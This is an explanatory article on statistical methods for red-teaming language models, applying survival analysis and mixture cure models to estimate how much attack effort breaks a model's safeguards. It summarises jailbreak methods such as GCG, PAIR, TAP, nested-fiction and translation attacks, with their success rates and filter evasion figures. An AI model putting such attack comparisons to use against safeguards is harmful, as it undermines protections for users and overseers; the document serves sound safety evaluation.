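# Estimating how much red-teaming it takes to jailbreak a model when some may never be broken

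## Unbroken models, censored data and the idea of an immune fraction

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out whether its safeguards hold. The attacker is looking for a jailbreak, an attack that gets the model to produce output its safeguards should prevent, such as working instructions for a weapon. In each attempt, the attacker writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge, often a second language model, decides whether the answer counts as a break. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) sets out these steps formally. The attempts come from a stated set of methods, called the attack family, and continue until one succeeds or the budget runs out. Language models can now be attackers too. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attacker model with no human expert in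 the loop found weaknesses in three Anthropic models within days.

A long run of failed attacks is harder to interpret than a successful attack. Suppose one model can never be broken by the kind of attack being used, while each attempt on another has a one in a thousand chance of success. The second model has an 82 percent chance of surviving 200 attempts, so after that many the two records will usually look the same. After 5,000 attempts they would probably differ, because the second model would have less than a 1 percent chance of being unbroken. Anyone deciding whether to release a model, or whether to pay for another month of testing, needs to know which kind of model they have. Medical statisticians have faced the same problem since the 1940s with patients who have not relapsed, and they developed the mixture cure model to deal with it.

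### What a success rate leaves out

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that the attack broke. A request normally counts as broken if any one of the responses to it passes the judge, so the rate depends on how many responses the attacker could draw. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the arithmetic. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success within K attempts is

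1 − (1 − p)^K

For the same target model with p = 0.01, this is 1 percent for a single attempt and about 60 percent for 90 attempts.

Their experiments show the effect on Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave it 50 harmful requests in plain wording, with no attack. In the baseline run, none broke. When they asked for 100 responses to each request, half of the requests broke according to a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. All 50 broke by a cruder test, which only checks whether stock refusal phrases are absent.

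The budget can also decide which attack looks stronger. On another open model, Vicuna-7B, an attack that keeps rephrasing the request led one that wraps it in nested fiction by 32 percentage points when the rephrasing attack could draw up to 25 responses per request and the fiction attack only one. When each could draw at most five, the rephrasing attack trailed by 50 points. The budget may not explain the whole reversal, since Nguyen and colleagues also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one.

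Reporting the attempt budget with the success rate helps, but it still gives only one point on a curve. Suppose 60 percent of prompts broke within 50 attempts on each of two models, but all the breaks came in the first three attempts on one model and were still arriving at attempt 48 on the other. The outlook for attempts 51 to 500 would be very different for the two models. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the plain success rate for ignoring the effort an attack takes, and records the point of first jailbreak instead.

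### Effort until the first break

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death, a relapse or the failure of a machine part. For jailbreaks, the "time" is effort, which may be measured in attempts, queries, dollars or expert hours. Each thing the tester tries to break is called a unit, and the tester records the effort it takes to break it for the first time. In the invented example below, the units are ten prompts, all put to the same language model, and effort is counted in attempts. The tester stops working on a prompt when it breaks or after 50 attempts.

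Six of the ten prompts break, at attempts 1, 2, 2, 5, 9 and 20, and each break is called an event. The other four are still unbroken after 50 attempts. Statisticians call these observations censored because we know only that the effort to first break is more than 50 attempts. The effort spent on a unit before testing stops is its follow-up, which is 50 attempts for each of these four.

| Attempt | Prompts still unbroken before it | Breaks | Hazard | S(t) after it |
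|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 21 to 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If T is the effort to first break, the survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that a prompt is still unbroken after t attempts. It starts at 1 and never rises. In the example, it drops to 0.4 at attempt 20 and then stays flat, forming a plateau. Testing stopped at the same point for all the censored prompts, so simple counting gives the curve. When testing stops at different points, analysts use the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which updates the estimated share of unbroken prompts at each break, using the prompts still under test.

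The hazard is the probability that a prompt breaks at attempt t, given that it has not broken earlier: h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t). Attempts missing from the table had no breaks, so their estimated hazard is zero. Estimates for single attempts are noisy in a set this small, and pooling them makes the pattern clearer. Over the first ten attempts on each prompt, the tester got five breaks in 69 attempts, about 7 percent. The next ten gave one break in 50 attempts, and attempts from 21 onward gave none in 120. The pooled hazard would fall even if every prompt kept a fixed per-attempt success rate, because the easy prompts break first and later attempts are made on the harder ones. A falling hazard therefore does not mean that the model becomes more resistant under attack.

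One mistake is to drop the four censored prompts because they have no recorded time of break. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports how a similar omission affected results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Leaving out the prompts with too few breaks to fit individually lowered the estimated average barrier, a logarithmic measure of how hard a prompt is to break, from 2.75 to 2.05. The typical prompt then looks about twice as easy to break as it does when the hard prompts are included.

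The opposite mistake is to assume that a model that hasn't been broken yet never will be. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent 20 prompts from one harm category to a small Qwen model up to ten times each, saw no break, and called the model "completely resistant" in that category. But if each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, all 200 would still fail about 13 percent of the time. Talokar and colleagues write the time to first jailbreak as infinite when no attack succeeds within the budget, which can encourage the same mistake, although their estimates correctly treat those cases as censored.

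### Splitting the survivors: the mixture cure model

Ordinary survival models have no place for "never". As Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain, such models assume that every unit will experience the event eventually, so S(t) must sink to zero if the follow-up is long enough. A mixture cure model drops that assumption. It divides the units into an immune group, which the attack family can never break however long it is applied, and a susceptible group, which it will break given enough effort:

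S(t) = π + (1 − π) S_u(t)

Here t is the effort spent and S(t) is the share of all units still unbroken after it, as before. The immune fraction π is the share of units that can never break, and 1 − π is the susceptible share. S_u(t) is the survival function of the susceptible units alone, with the u standing for "uncured", the medical word for them. It describes the latency distribution, the spread of effort to first break among units that do break in the end. The formula is a weighted average: an immune unit is unbroken after t with probability 1, a susceptible one with probability S_u(t). As t grows, S_u(t) goes to zero and S(t) settles at π, which is how an immune fraction produces a plateau. (Many statisticians write p for the susceptible share, so that π = 1 − p.)

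As a simple example of a latency distribution, suppose that every susceptible prompt has the same per-attempt success rate of 0.15, so that S_u(t) = 0.85^t, and that π = 0.4. S(t) is then 0.91 after one attempt, 0.67 after five, 0.54 after nine and 0.42 after twenty, and it barely changes after that. These values fit the observed shares in the table (0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4) reasonably well for a sample of ten prompts.

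Fitting the model yields an estimate of π, and from it a probability of immunity for each survivor. By Bayes' rule, a unit still unbroken after t is immune with probability

π / [π + (1 − π) S_u(t)]

and the denominator is just S(t). Before any testing this probability equals π. It rises with every failed attempt, because susceptible units keep dropping out and immune ones do not. With the numbers above it is 0.40 at the start, 0.60 after five failed attempts and over 0.999 after fifty.

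That last figure may be wrong, because it depends on all susceptible prompts being equally easy to break. Suppose π is 0.3 and some susceptible prompts are much harder than others, so that one in seven outlasts 50 attempts. S(50) is again 0.4, but now a survivor is immune with probability 0.75. Of the four unbroken prompts, we would expect three to be immune and one to be merely slow to break. Before reporting any value of π, an analyst has to establish whether the records are enough to distinguish between such fits, which is the question of identifiability.

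The fit would not show which of the four prompts is the slow one, because with equal follow-up and no other data to distinguish them, they all get the same 0.75. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues advise reading a cure model as a description of proportions in a population, not a way to classify individuals. A language model treated as a single unit therefore has no immune fraction to estimate. For the two models that each survived 200 attempts, an analyst would have to test each on many prompts and fit a separate π to each set.

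Ignoring an immune group when one exists produces poor estimates. Amico and Van Keilegom (2017), in *Cure models in survival analysis*, simulated 250 data sets of 300 units, with 32 percent of the units cured, and fitted each set with and without a cured group. The standard model, which has no cured group, overestimated baseline survival and got the effects of the explanatory variables badly wrong, while the cure model came close on both. The test favored the cure model, because the data were generated from one and had a long plateau. It doesn't show how a cure model behaves when no units are cured, which may be the case for jailbreaks.

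### Boag's patients and the meaning of "cured"

The model goes back to Boag, who in 1949 studied the survival of cancer patients treated at several English centres. Among patients who died of the disease, survival times followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time was normally distributed. But Boag saw that a group treated early would also include many people who were alive and without symptoms ten years later, and inferred that "a proportion of the patients was permanently cured by the treatment". Boag's model therefore combined a cured share with a log-normal latency distribution for everyone else. In 1952 Berkson and Gage proposed a version with an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard. Amico and Van Keilegom note that economists have since applied the same idea to unemployed people who never find another job, and engineers to devices that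 never fail.

Boag fitted the model to records of 121 women with breast cancer. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) redraws the survival curve from those data and estimates a cured share of 0.30 from its plateau, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.48. The interval is wide, even though the sample is twelve times the size of the ten-prompt example. Deaths seem to stop at about 90 months, but one more patient died at 120.6 months. A study that closed at ten years would have missed that death and shown a flat end to the curve. Maller and colleagues treat a plateau as only suggestive evidence of cures, since one can appear by chance when nobody is cured.

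Medicine uses the word "cured" loosely too. When the event is death from any cause, nobody is immune, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues define the cured share as the patients whose hazard becomes negligible after long enough follow-up. But doctors have an external benchmark. *Estimating the loss of lifetime function using flexible parametric relative survival models* defines patients as statistically cured once their hazard has fallen to that of the general population. Doctors also often know of a mechanism that could explain a cure or immunity. A surgeon can remove a whole tumour, and a child who is immune to malaria will not contract it however long the study runs.

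There is no general population to compare an unbreakable prompt with, and the way language models generate text tends to count against a prompt being unbreakable. The models normally pick each word at random from a range of candidates, so an answer that almost never appears may still have some small probability of appearing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from their 100-response experiment that training seems to make unsafe answers rarer without ruling them out. A per-attempt success rate of exactly zero is therefore a strong claim, and no practical test could distinguish it from a rate of one in ten million. The rate can still be exactly zero, for example when a fixed filter blocks a particular prompt every time it is sent.

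Rewording the prompt might, and this is the larger difference from medicine, because attackers read the literature and come back with new methods. Immunity to jailbreaks is therefore only meaningful relative to a stated family of attacks, and it may vanish when someone adds a technique to that family. It also can't be safely assumed to carry over from one version of a model to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports a marked gain in robustness from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, most of which was lost in the point release, Fable 5.1.

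### Cure models and jailbreak data so far

Researchers began applying survival analysis to this field in 2025. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, counted the responses a model generates before its first unsafe one, censoring the count at the sampling budget. Their experiments concerned toxic text, but they noted that the method also covers jailbreaking. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applied survival models to adversarial conversations, with an inconsistent answer as the event. Talokar and colleagues (2026) and Topol (2026) presented survival curves for jailbreaks. None of this work estimates an immune fraction. Biroli's model treats never-broken prompts as censored observations but gives every prompt some chance of breaking, so it assumes that π is zero.

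Searches in December 2026 found no published analysis that fits a mixture cure model, under that name, to jailbreak records. The closest analysis is in a supplement to *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which fits a model where one group of prompts has a success rate of exactly zero and the rates for the rest vary. The model did not match the data it was fitted to, and the paper draws no conclusion from it about larger budgets.

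## Defining the test: unit, effort, attack family and success

Whether a prompt counts as immune depends on four choices the tester must make before collecting data: the unit, the measure of effort, the attack family and the definition of a break. The choice of attack family, for example, can nearly reverse the result. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) put the same 200 harmful requests to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Eight templates that wrap a request in nested fiction broke none of them, while an attack that rewrites each request and then sets it in a scenario broke 97 percent.

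Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same point about attack success rates. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity. The tester has to define that quantity by stating what counts as success, which population the harmful requests come from, and what methods and resources the attacker has. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and each rate measures its own accurately.

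Published comparisons often fail this test. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, an attack that varies the target model's sampling settings scored 89 percent on Llama 2 13B, while GCG, which uses gradients to search for a suffix that weakens refusals, scored 31 percent. But the sampling attack drew 392 responses per request and was scored on the most harmful-looking one, while GCG drew only one. A request with a 1 percent chance of success on each response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Estimated immune fractions need the same care because they depend on all four choices.

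### Unit: prompts, models or sessions

The most common unit is the prompt, meaning a harmful request that the attack may reword on each attempt. The immune fraction π is the share of a set of requests that the attack family can never break on one model, so it depends heavily on what is in the set. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 "harmful" prompts from a large jailbreak study and found many that no provider's policy would forbid, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Depending on the model, between 31 and 52 percent of the prompts had succeeded without any attack. Such prompts break on the first attempt and lower π. If half of a set is harmless and 60 percent of the other half is immune, the tester will report a π of 30 percent.

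When the unit is a whole model, π is the share of models that never break. A model normally counts as broken once an attack succeeds on any prompt, so π can't be calculated from the share of immune prompts alone. Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts on each of ten models, and 40 percent of the 1,000 prompt-model pairs are immune. Then π is zero if each model has 40 immune prompts, but 40 percent if four models are immune on every prompt and the other six on none.

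There are also too few models for a good estimate. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten, which is a lot for a study of this kind, but four of them were the same 8-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training, so they provide less information than four unrelated models would.

The third option is the session, one continuous effort by a person or an automated attacker against one target. An immune session would never succeed even if it went on forever, though this may be because of the attacker's limitations. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a model's refusals stay in the conversation and make later refusals more likely. A session can therefore keep failing on a prompt where a fresh session would succeed. Sessions are useful for estimating how many would-be attackers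 will succeed, but π then depends on the attackers as much as on the model.

### Effort: what to count

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Complete tries, each with a verdict | Differences in cost between tries |
| Target queries | Responses from the target model | Work by attacker models, response length, time spent writing templates |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations by all the models involved | Human work and the risk of detection |
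| Dollars | Anything with a price | Anything without one, and changes in price |
| Expert hours | Human work | Differences in skill and computing costs |

He and colleagues argue for measuring effort in target queries. Every attack that works from outside the model has to make them, testers can count them exactly, and providers limit them through quotas and account suspensions. Their protocol counts every response toward the budget, including refusals and blocked calls. When they compared 11 attacks this way, the ranking changed with the budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack called TAP, in which a second model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, had broken 60.5 percent of requests after five queries. Best-of-N, which makes random changes such as switching letters to capitals, had broken 43.5 percent. After 100 queries, Best-of-N led by 96.0 percent to 91.5 percent. The survival curve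 is one minus the success rate at each budget, so the curves for these two attacks cross, and no single budget can show which attack is better.

An attack can also use fewer target queries by making more calls to its own attacker model. In another of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the rewriting attack, ReNeLLM, broke 60 percent of the requests with only one target query each, but it first made an average of 17 attacker calls. PAIR, in which an attacker model revises the prompt after each refusal, needed up to 13 target queries but only seven attacker calls.

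Multi-turn attacks show the same sensitivity to budgets. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them with up to 50 interactions each, and again with at most ten and no restarts. On GPT-4o with the larger budget, XTeaming, which can start over with a new strategy when one fails, had a success rate of 88 percent, compared with 74 percent for the simpler Crescendo. With the smaller budget, XTeaming did worse than Crescendo, at 72 percent to 79 percent.

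Ehghaghi and colleagues instead measure computation, in trillions of arithmetic operations (TFLOPs). On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, breaking half of the requests took an average of 23 TFLOPs per request with templates, 39 with PAIR and 400 with GCG. This gap doesn't show in a count of steps, because each GCG step runs the target model on 128 candidate suffixes. But computation also rises with the target's size. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the half-billion version, but a model with 14 times as many parameters also takes about 14 times as much computation to run. Most of the apparent gain in robustness therefore comes from the target's size.

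They also record the effort as infinite, much as Talokar and colleagues do, when an attack fails to break half of the requests within its ten-step budget. One such entry is for GCG against a version of Tulu 3, although GCG had already broken 31 percent of the requests. The entry is therefore only a censored observation, meaning that ten steps were not enough to break half.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, prefer to measure effort in target calls rather than computation because each call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Their metric lowers the score for a success by up to 20 percent, depending on how many calls it took. For PAIR the deduction is exactly 20 percent on all three target models, because every run used all 20 iterations and the metric counted them all. Survival analysis would need the iteration at which each prompt first produced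 a jailbreak.

Switching from queries to dollars or computation rescales the horizontal axis of the survival curve but doesn't make a breakable prompt immune, provided that more of one always means more of the other. The safety research group FAR.AI uses dollars in its cost metric. Expert hours are different because experts learn and invent new methods as they work. The attack family therefore grows during the test, and "never, however long it is applied" no longer refers to a fixed set of attacks. If the provider bans the tester's account after 300 queries, the prompt is censored at 300. The safeguard may have worked very well, but someone with a new account could continue the attack.

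### Attack family: when immunity is possible

A prompt is immune if its per-attempt success rate stays at exactly zero. Whether a prompt can be immune depends on how the attack family generates attempts and how the target model selects tokens.

| Attack family and sampling | Can a prompt be immune? |
|---|---|
| Finite list of templates, deterministic output | Yes, and running the whole list shows which prompts are |
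| One fixed wording, full random sampling | Only if a filter stops every harmful answer, or no possible answer would count as a break |
| One fixed wording, truncated sampling | Yes, if every harmful answer needs a word that the sampler excludes |
| Endless random rewordings | Only if every rewording fails for one of these reasons |
| Any prompt the attacker can write | Probably not, unless there is a filter or the model lacks the knowledge |

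The finite list is the clearest case. In their tests, He and colleagues ran each template once at temperature 0, where the model always picks the token (a word or part of a word) with the highest score. After the last template, a bigger budget changes nothing. Eight templates that disguise requests as programming tasks left 16.5 percent of the requests unbroken on gpt-oss-120b. Apart from judge errors, that is the immune fraction for those templates, and the tester can count it without fitting a cure model.

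This works only if the same input always produces the same output. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes that as a common belief about temperature 0, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why it is false in practice. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. A template that failed once could therefore succeed on a second run if a near-tie determines whether the model refuses or gives a harmful answer. Running the list several times would show how often this happens.

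*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) notes that softmax, the usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so with random sampling every possible answer has some chance of appearing, including the harmful ones. Over enough independent attempts, a harmful answer will appear. No prompt is therefore strictly immune, unless something outside the model blocks the answer or the judge wouldn't count any possible answer as a break.

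However, the number of attempts needed may be very large. If the only way to a harmful answer is through ten tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, the chance of success per attempt is 10⁻²⁰. At a billion attempts per second, the average wait would be about 3,000 years, so the prompt is immune for practical purposes.

Most deployed systems truncate the distribution before sampling, so a harmful answer can have a probability of exactly zero. Top-k sampling, which *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) defines formally, keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and gives all others zero probability. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes several related methods, such as top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With truncation, a prompt is immune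 if every harmful answer includes at least one excluded token. This condition is hard to meet because there are usually many ways to phrase a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues used both top-k (k = 40) and top-p (p = 0.9) when they drew 100 responses to each plain request from Llama 2, and half of the requests still produced a harmful response.

The sampling settings therefore belong in the definition of the test. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 chat models at each of 49 settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. Higher temperatures made many prompts harder to break, but raised the success rate of more prompts from practically zero to slightly above it. A tester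 could lower the apparent immune fraction by raising the temperature, without changing the model or the attack.

Filters can also reduce the chance of a jailbreak to exactly zero. *FlashSampling* (2026) describes how a sampler can ban a token by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Providers also run separate filters that block whole requests or answers, but these may let other wordings through. When He and colleagues attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6 with requests disguised as code, the provider's filter stopped 40 percent of the calls, and 46 percent of the requests broke within 20 queries. Without the disguise, the filter stopped 15 percent of the calls, and 57 percent of the requests broke. A filter makes a prompt immune only if it stops every wording in the attack family that would otherwise work.

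If the family includes every prompt that an attacker could write, there is a theoretical argument against immunity. Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, where the ill-behaved one has a small weight α before any prompt arrives. A prompt written in the style of the ill-behaved component shifts weight towards it. They prove that, if the two components differ enough, some prompt will bring the model's average behavior within ε of the ill-behaved component's level or worse, and that it needs a length of only

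(1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences. Here β is the least amount by which the components differ per sentence, measured by a standard statistical distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making bad behavior a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. For Llama models they estimated β at 5 to 20 and log(1/α) at 18 to 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives between one and seven sentences.

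The theorem requires α to be above zero, which nobody can verify for a particular behavior. The estimates come from fine-tuned stand-ins for the two components and concern traits such as agreeableness. A model may well have an agreeable side that a prompt can bring out, but it can't give correct instructions for a weapon if it never learned them. The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, so a request can still be immune to eight fixed templates if none of them is that prompt. The result does undermine any claim that a model without filters is immune to prompting in general.

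### Success: what the judge counts as a break

The last choice is the rule for deciding whether an answer counts as a break, and it can matter more than the attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 requests on three models, using an attack that translates each request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Of the 150 cases, 96.0 percent counted as broken by keyword matching, which checks for stock refusal phrases, 62.7 percent by a fine-tuned classifier, and 2.7 percent by their stricter judge, a Qwen3 model. The attack ranked first of eight by keyword matching and last by the Qwen3 scores. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers from one model, they found that 31 had just translated the request back into English. At most 4 percent of the cases could be immune according to the keyword results, but up to 97 percent could be according to the Qwen3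 results.

Judges built on language models also disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues rescored five multi-turn attacks, each originally scored by its own judge, and counted a success only if three judges agreed. On GPT-4o, the success rate of an attack that gradually escalates its requests fell from 87 to 18 percent, while Crescendo's fell only from 74 to 65 percent. The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which an attack's success rate was 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet under a ChatGPT judge.

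Using the same judge throughout does not solve the problem. If α now stands for the true success rate of a single response, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of real breaks that the judge catches and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as breaks. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50 percent and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each. The measured rates are 60 and 46 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each model. This could easily happen in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against human labels and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and target model.

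Repeated attempts make false positives much more likely. If the judge wrongly reports a break on a fraction f of failed attempts, and these errors are independent, it will record an immune prompt as broken within K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 1 percent would mark 39.5 percent of unbroken requests as broken after 50 attempts. Even an error rate of 0.1 percent produces many false breaks in a long test. The table assumes that 40 percent of prompts are immune and that all the susceptible ones have already broken.

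| Attempts per prompt | Immune prompts recorded as broken | Share of all prompts recorded as unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 38% |
| 100 | 10% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 15% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.3% |

The plateau in the survival curve, which should stay at 40 percent, sinks towards zero. In these records an immune prompt is indistinguishable from a susceptible one with a success rate of one in a thousand, so a cure model fitted to a long test would put π near zero, and more testing would make the error larger. To keep the share of immune prompts wrongly recorded as broken below 5 percent over 1,000 attempts, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be below about one in 19,500. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the judge meets this limit would require testing it on about 58,000 failed attacks without a false positive.

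False positives do less damage if they are concentrated on a few prompts, as can happen when a judge repeatedly misreads one style of refusal but not others. If a tenth of the immune prompts had a false-positive rate of 1 percent and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.1 percent, but only about 10 percent of the immune prompts would be recorded as broken after 1,000 attempts each. The average error rate is therefore not enough to correct π. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge accuracy separately for each target model and attack method. For long tests, it would also help to report it for each prompt.

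False positives take little work to catch. Testers stop attacking a prompt at its first recorded break, so they have at most one answer per prompt to check, and a person can read 200 answers in a day or two. If a break turns out to be false, testers can resume the attack where it stopped. If they don't resume it, the prompt should go into the data as censored at that attempt.

False negatives, real breaks that the judge misses, have the opposite effect. If the judge misses half of them at random, a prompt with a true success rate of one in 1,000 appears to have a rate of one in 2,000, and its chance of appearing to survive 1,000 attempts rises from 37 to 61 percent. With enough attempts, the judge will still record a break, so random misses stretch the latency distribution without changing the true plateau, although a short test will show more survivors.

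Systematic misses are more serious, because they make breakable prompts look immune. In tests by Nguyen et al., the fine-tuned classifier counted no successes in 150 cases of the nested-fiction attack, while the Qwen3 judge counted 56. They had no human labels to show which was right. If the Qwen3 judge was right, the classifier would have kept indicating perfect robustness however long the test ran. Cutting answers short before judging them could have the same effect. He et al. passed only the first 1,024 tokens of each answer to the judge, so any harmful content after that point would not count.

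Checking for missed breaks takes more work than checking for false positives, because an unbroken prompt may have a thousand attempts scored as failures, and any of them could be a break. A tester can't read them all, but can have a second judge of a different type score them and then read the highest-scoring answers for each unbroken prompt. These prompts determine π, so the tester should spend most of the reading time on them.

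## Recording attempts and drawing the survival curve

The log should have one row for every attempt, even though drawing a survival curve requires only the effort the tester spent on each unit and whether it broke. With only those two facts, an analyst can't later correct a wrong verdict, measure effort in dollars instead of attempts, or find out why testing stopped.

| What to log | What it is for |
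|---|---|
| The unit, and the attempt's place in its sequence | Finding the attempt number of the first break |
| Prompt, answer and sampling settings | Letting a second judge rescore the attempt |
| Queries, tokens, dollars and hours | Redrawing the curve in another measure of effort |
| Verdict, judge version and later corrections | Moving or removing a break if the verdict was wrong |
| Reason for stopping | Checking whether the stop had to do with how hard the unit was |
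| Version of the model and its safeguards | Keeping attempts on different systems apart |
| Attacker, and which units it attacked before | Checking whether it improved during the test |

*inspect ai.log* documents a format that covers most of this. The format belongs to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. For each unit, the log records the events in order, the tokens used, the scores with their edit history, any errors and retries, and the limit that halted the run. If a tester changes a setting mid-run, the log also records the new value and the time of the change. It can't show changes on the provider's side, since a company may update a filter without renaming the model. One way to catch such changes is to date every attempt and resend a fixed set of control prompts at intervals. A clear shift in their success rate would suggest that the safeguards have changed.

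Testers need to number parallel attempts before sending them. If a tester sends 25 at once and records only that at least one worked, the first break could be anywhere from attempt 1 to attempt 25. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, call this interval censoring and give the example of cancer patients whom doctors examine only at three and six months.

Why a run stopped matters most when the failure was technical. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four language models each tried 100 times to hack the same vulnerable system. Thirty-one of Claude's runs ended before any exploit, mostly because of API errors, so its reported average of 4.03 iterations to the first exploit covers only the other 69. GPT-4o-mini's average of 6.04 covers all 100 of its runs, which makes the two figures hard to compare. Using the logs,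 an analyst could keep the 31 runs and censor each one at the iteration where it stopped.

### The Kaplan-Meier curve by hand

For each attempt number k, let n_k be the number of prompts that received attempt k, and d_k the number that broke on it. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival after t attempts is

Ŝ(t) = (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t)

Each factor estimates the chance that a prompt which reached attempt k also survived it. A censored prompt counts in n_k for every attempt it received, then drops out of the calculation.

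Suppose a tester plans 50 attempts on each of ten new prompts. Six break, at attempts 1, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 24. A server outage stops testing on one prompt after 4 attempts and on another after 15. The last two are still unbroken after 50.

| Attempt k | Prompts that received it (n_k) | Breaks (d_k) | 1 − d_k/n_k | Ŝ after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
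| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |

Only six prompts reached attempt 6, because three had already broken and the outage had interrupted another. Counting the two interrupted prompts as survivors of all 50 attempts would give a final survival estimate of 0.40, and dropping them would give 0.25.

The usual standard error, known as Greenwood's formula, is

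Ŝ(t) × √( Σ d_k / [n_k (n_k − d_k)] )

with the sum running over all attempts up to t. For Ŝ(50) it comes to 0.17. Talokar and colleagues calculate their intervals on a transformed scale, log(−log Ŝ), which keeps both ends between 0 and 1. Here that gives a 95 percent interval from 0.06 to 0.62. Clark and colleagues note that the limits are often wide at the tail and suggest cutting the plot off before the end of follow-up. That advice suits a cancer trial better than a search for immune prompts, where the tail is the part that matters. Printing the number of prompts still under test beneath the curve would serve readers better.

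The curve also gives the cumulative failure at each budget, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting. A tally of breaks at each step can't replace the curve, because it leaves out n_k. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that 247 of the TAP attack's 477 successes on Fable 5 came at the first refinement step, and interprets this as a sign that the models' deeper refusals are stable. But the same pattern would appear if easy requests broke first.

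### One number without extrapolation

The average effort to first break is infinite if even one prompt in the set is immune, and the median doesn't exist if more than half never break. The restricted mean avoids both problems by stopping at a chosen horizon of τ attempts:

RM(τ) = Ŝ(0) + Ŝ(1) + … + Ŝ(τ − 1)

The restricted mean, RM(τ), is the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve up to τ. It estimates the average number of attempts per prompt if the tester stops at the first break or after τ attempts, whichever comes first. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it with a horizon of 20 steps, for agents that can end an episode early by making a claim. For the ten prompts above, RM(50) is 21.7 attempts.

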